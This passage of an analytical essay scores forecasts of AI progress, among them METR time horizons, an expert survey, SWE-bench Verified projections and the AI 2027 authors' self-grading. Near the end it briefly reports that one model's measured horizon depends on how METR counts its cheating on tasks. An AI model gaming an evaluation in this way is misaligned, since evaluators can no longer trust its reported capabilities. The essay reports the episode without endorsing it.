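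People were also slow to adjust their forecasts to the faster pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours.

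| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |

The experts and superforecasters had, in effect, predicted that METR's old trend would continue. A doubling time of four months would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

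Anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen the new result, so these forecasts weren't entirely fixed in advance. A jump in May also doesn't establish the pace for the rest of the year. But the forecasts were for the highest value, which can only rise, so the public's median was too low. The new result was also close to the other two medians.

The panel's longer forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Growing from the 3.4 hours the experts forecast for the end of 2026 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so reaching eight hours in 2030 would mean a doubling time of at least two and a half years. If the horizon instead doubled every seven months from Mythos Preview's value, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

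Cotra made her predictions for 2026 on January 14, when the longest measured time horizon was Opus 4.5's five hours. Within weeks, she felt that her software forecasts were "much too conservative." She changed her mind ten months before the forecasts were due, so their final accuracy was not yet known.

### A benchmark that rose more slowly

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks AI models to fix real bugs in open-source software, erred in the opposite direction. Pimpale and colleagues began by backtesting six methods on 38 AI models. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a score with an S-curve.

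One of these general measures was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI models' answers. The other was PC-1, a single number that captures as much of the variation in models' benchmark scores as possible. Pimpale and colleagues split the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) for the best AI models, in percentage points.

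| Intermediate step | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with PC-1 did best in the backtests, but PC-1 requires scores on many benchmarks, so the forecasts used the runner-up, release date with Elo. The ranking is uncertain because each backtest included only a few of the best AI models, some test periods lasted only two months, and Elo was either second-best or worst depending on the input. The backtests also used question-answering benchmarks, while the forecasts were for agents, which are AI models that work through a task with software tools.

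In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 (85% in their paper's introduction). The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The forecast was six points too high, a smaller error than was typical in the backtest. Their central estimate for a score of 90% was March 2026, which suggests they were about three months too early.

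The forecasters had warned that their prediction might be too low, because their data came mostly from AI models without reasoning training and the forecast left out the gains from letting models compute for longer. Those gains came, but the score was still lower than predicted. One possible reason is that the forecasters assumed a ceiling of 100%, while scores on a benchmark with faulty tests level off below that.

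A second forecast was that AI models would score 54% in a deliberately simple set-up. The best public score is not a valid test of this forecast, because scores depend so much on the set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the forecasters' own simple set-up and 62% in the best public one.

The forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, were 66% for the best agents and 55% for the simple set-up. The forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts. The 95% interval for when AI models would reach 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is reasonable given data from only eight AI models, but very few outcomes could have shown it to be wrong.

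Other forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores were also too high. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 predicted 88% by the end of that year. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it had risen only to 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. In the same year, coding ability rose faster than METR's trend on one measure and more slowly than forecast on another. This is partly because METR's trend was an average over six years, while the SWE-bench forecasters already expected rapid progress.

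### Predicting one measure from others

METR takes weeks to measure an AI model, so people try to predict METR's results from the benchmark scores that companies publish on release day. In February 2026, one forecaster did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to Epoch's index, refitted it, and fitted a line relating the resulting capability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons for eight AI models from 2025.

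The line gave Codex a horizon close to 8.7 hours, the average guess of the forecaster's Twitter followers. It put Opus 4.6 far above their guess of 7.9 hours, mainly because Opus had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles rated hardest in the index. The forecaster suspected that companies publish the benchmarks where their models look best, and settled on 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

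Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with scores on many benchmarks. Its ARC-AGI-2 score was so high that the refitted index rated the puzzles as easier than before, which made Opus's score on them less impressive. The index also rated SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark on which Codex had a score, as more difficult than before. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, even though neither model had new results.

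METR published both horizons on February 20, the day the forecaster revised the guesses. It estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, the figure in Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex Hits 6.5-Hour Task Success Horizon per METR Analysis*. The forecaster's first guess was 0.7 doublings too low for Opus and 0.3 too high for Codex. The extra data made the ranking worse, and the forecaster had distrusted a high estimate for Opus that turned out to be in the right direction. METR's interval for Opus is wide enough to include all these guesses, so this was a weak test of the method.

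### *AI 2027* as graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project graded its scenario, *AI 2027*, by pace, where 1 means that a quantity changed as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted $500 billion by June, and the valuation reached that level by October, a pace of roughly a third. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

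The first overall grade, in early 2026, was about 65%, but it depends on how the 15 predictions are combined. Seven of them concerned computing power, so the forecasters averaged within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulated path that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in a misdrawn graph that the forecasters had shared widely. The forecast therefore looks about right when judged by the simulations, but much too fast to anyone who took the graph as the official prediction.

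In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for their forecasts. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if that pace continued, or in early 2028 if the pace were 60%.

The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't mean that progress sped up by that much, because the forecasters also changed the evaluation. They removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench Verified had been one of the clearest misses. They also revised their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start of the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that this revision alone lowers the measured pace for research speed-up, regardless of what has happened since. Their largest miss was on public attention to AI, where the survey they had chosen showed no change.

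By November, the same group thought it had been too cautious in one respect. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Everyone in the group now expected an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system an even chance of arriving before 2029.

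A single estimate from METR changed the assessment from behind schedule to ahead of schedule, but METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the acceleration would be considerably smaller. The estimate also covers only one company.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam says that *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI does in practice. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI models handle much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either forecast implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable detail, so his evidence and METR's estimate mostly describe different companies.

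Some of METR's own results fit his view. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecast of time horizons can therefore be accurate even when people draw the wrong conclusions from it about research. According to Epoch AI, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about when human-level AI will arrive largely because Erdil trusts benchmarks less as a guide to it. Scoring their benchmark forecasts therefore wouldn't settle who is right.

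### Slope, shape or starting value

The table brings the cases together, along with the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data.

| Forecast | Direction of the error | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and MMLU, 2021 | Too slow | Slope, after a sudden advance |
| METR's seven-month doubling | Too slow | Slope, possibly starting value |
| S-curve fitted to METR's data | Too slow | Shape (a ceiling set too low) |
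| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Too slow so far | Slope |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | Slightly too fast | Probably shape near the top |
| Horizons from other benchmarks | Too low for Opus 4.6, too high for Codex | Conversion between measures |
| *AI 2027*, predictions for 2025 | Too fast overall, about right for horizons | Differs by quantity |

Forecasts of time horizons mostly predicted growth that was too slow, most often because forecasters applied a long-run average growth rate to a period of faster growth. This is weaker evidence of a general bias than the number of rows suggests, because three of the rows use METR's horizons from the same 18 months. One burst of progress in 2025 and early 2026 could explain all three.

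The projections that were too fast have less in common than those that were too slow. *AI 2027* overestimated SWE-bench scores, which had little room left to rise, and its other overestimates included a company valuation and research speed-up. A forecaster who steepened every curve to correct for the slow projections would have done worse on all of these.

### Why current fits are hard to score

METR's January 2026 trends can no longer be tested properly, because the time horizons they project soon exceed the range the task suite can measure. The table starts each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

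| Doubling time | Passes 16 hours | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | October 2026 | 22 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | June 2026 | 45 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | April 2026 | 122 hours |

All three values for the end of the year are above 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable, so the January suite can't be used to distinguish them. It can still be used to roughly score the predicted dates of crossing 16 hours. Mythos Preview, released in April, matches the fastest trend, though an error in Opus 4.5's horizon could move each predicted date by months. Later outcomes are too uncertain to use. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating, so a forecast of 45 hours would be either four times too high or at least six times too low.

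The 80% horizon is shorter, so it stays within the suite's range for longer. *AI 2027*'s typical path puts it at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes would require more than five doublings in under nine months. A result anywhere near the forecast would again be far outside what the January tasks can measure.

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November extend the range, but they also change the measure. Scoring an older forecast on the new suite requires converting it, using AI models that METR has tested on both suites. In January, that conversion would have multiplied GPT-5's horizon by 1.55 but Opus 4.5's by only 1.11. At 131 days per doubling, that difference equals about two months of progress.
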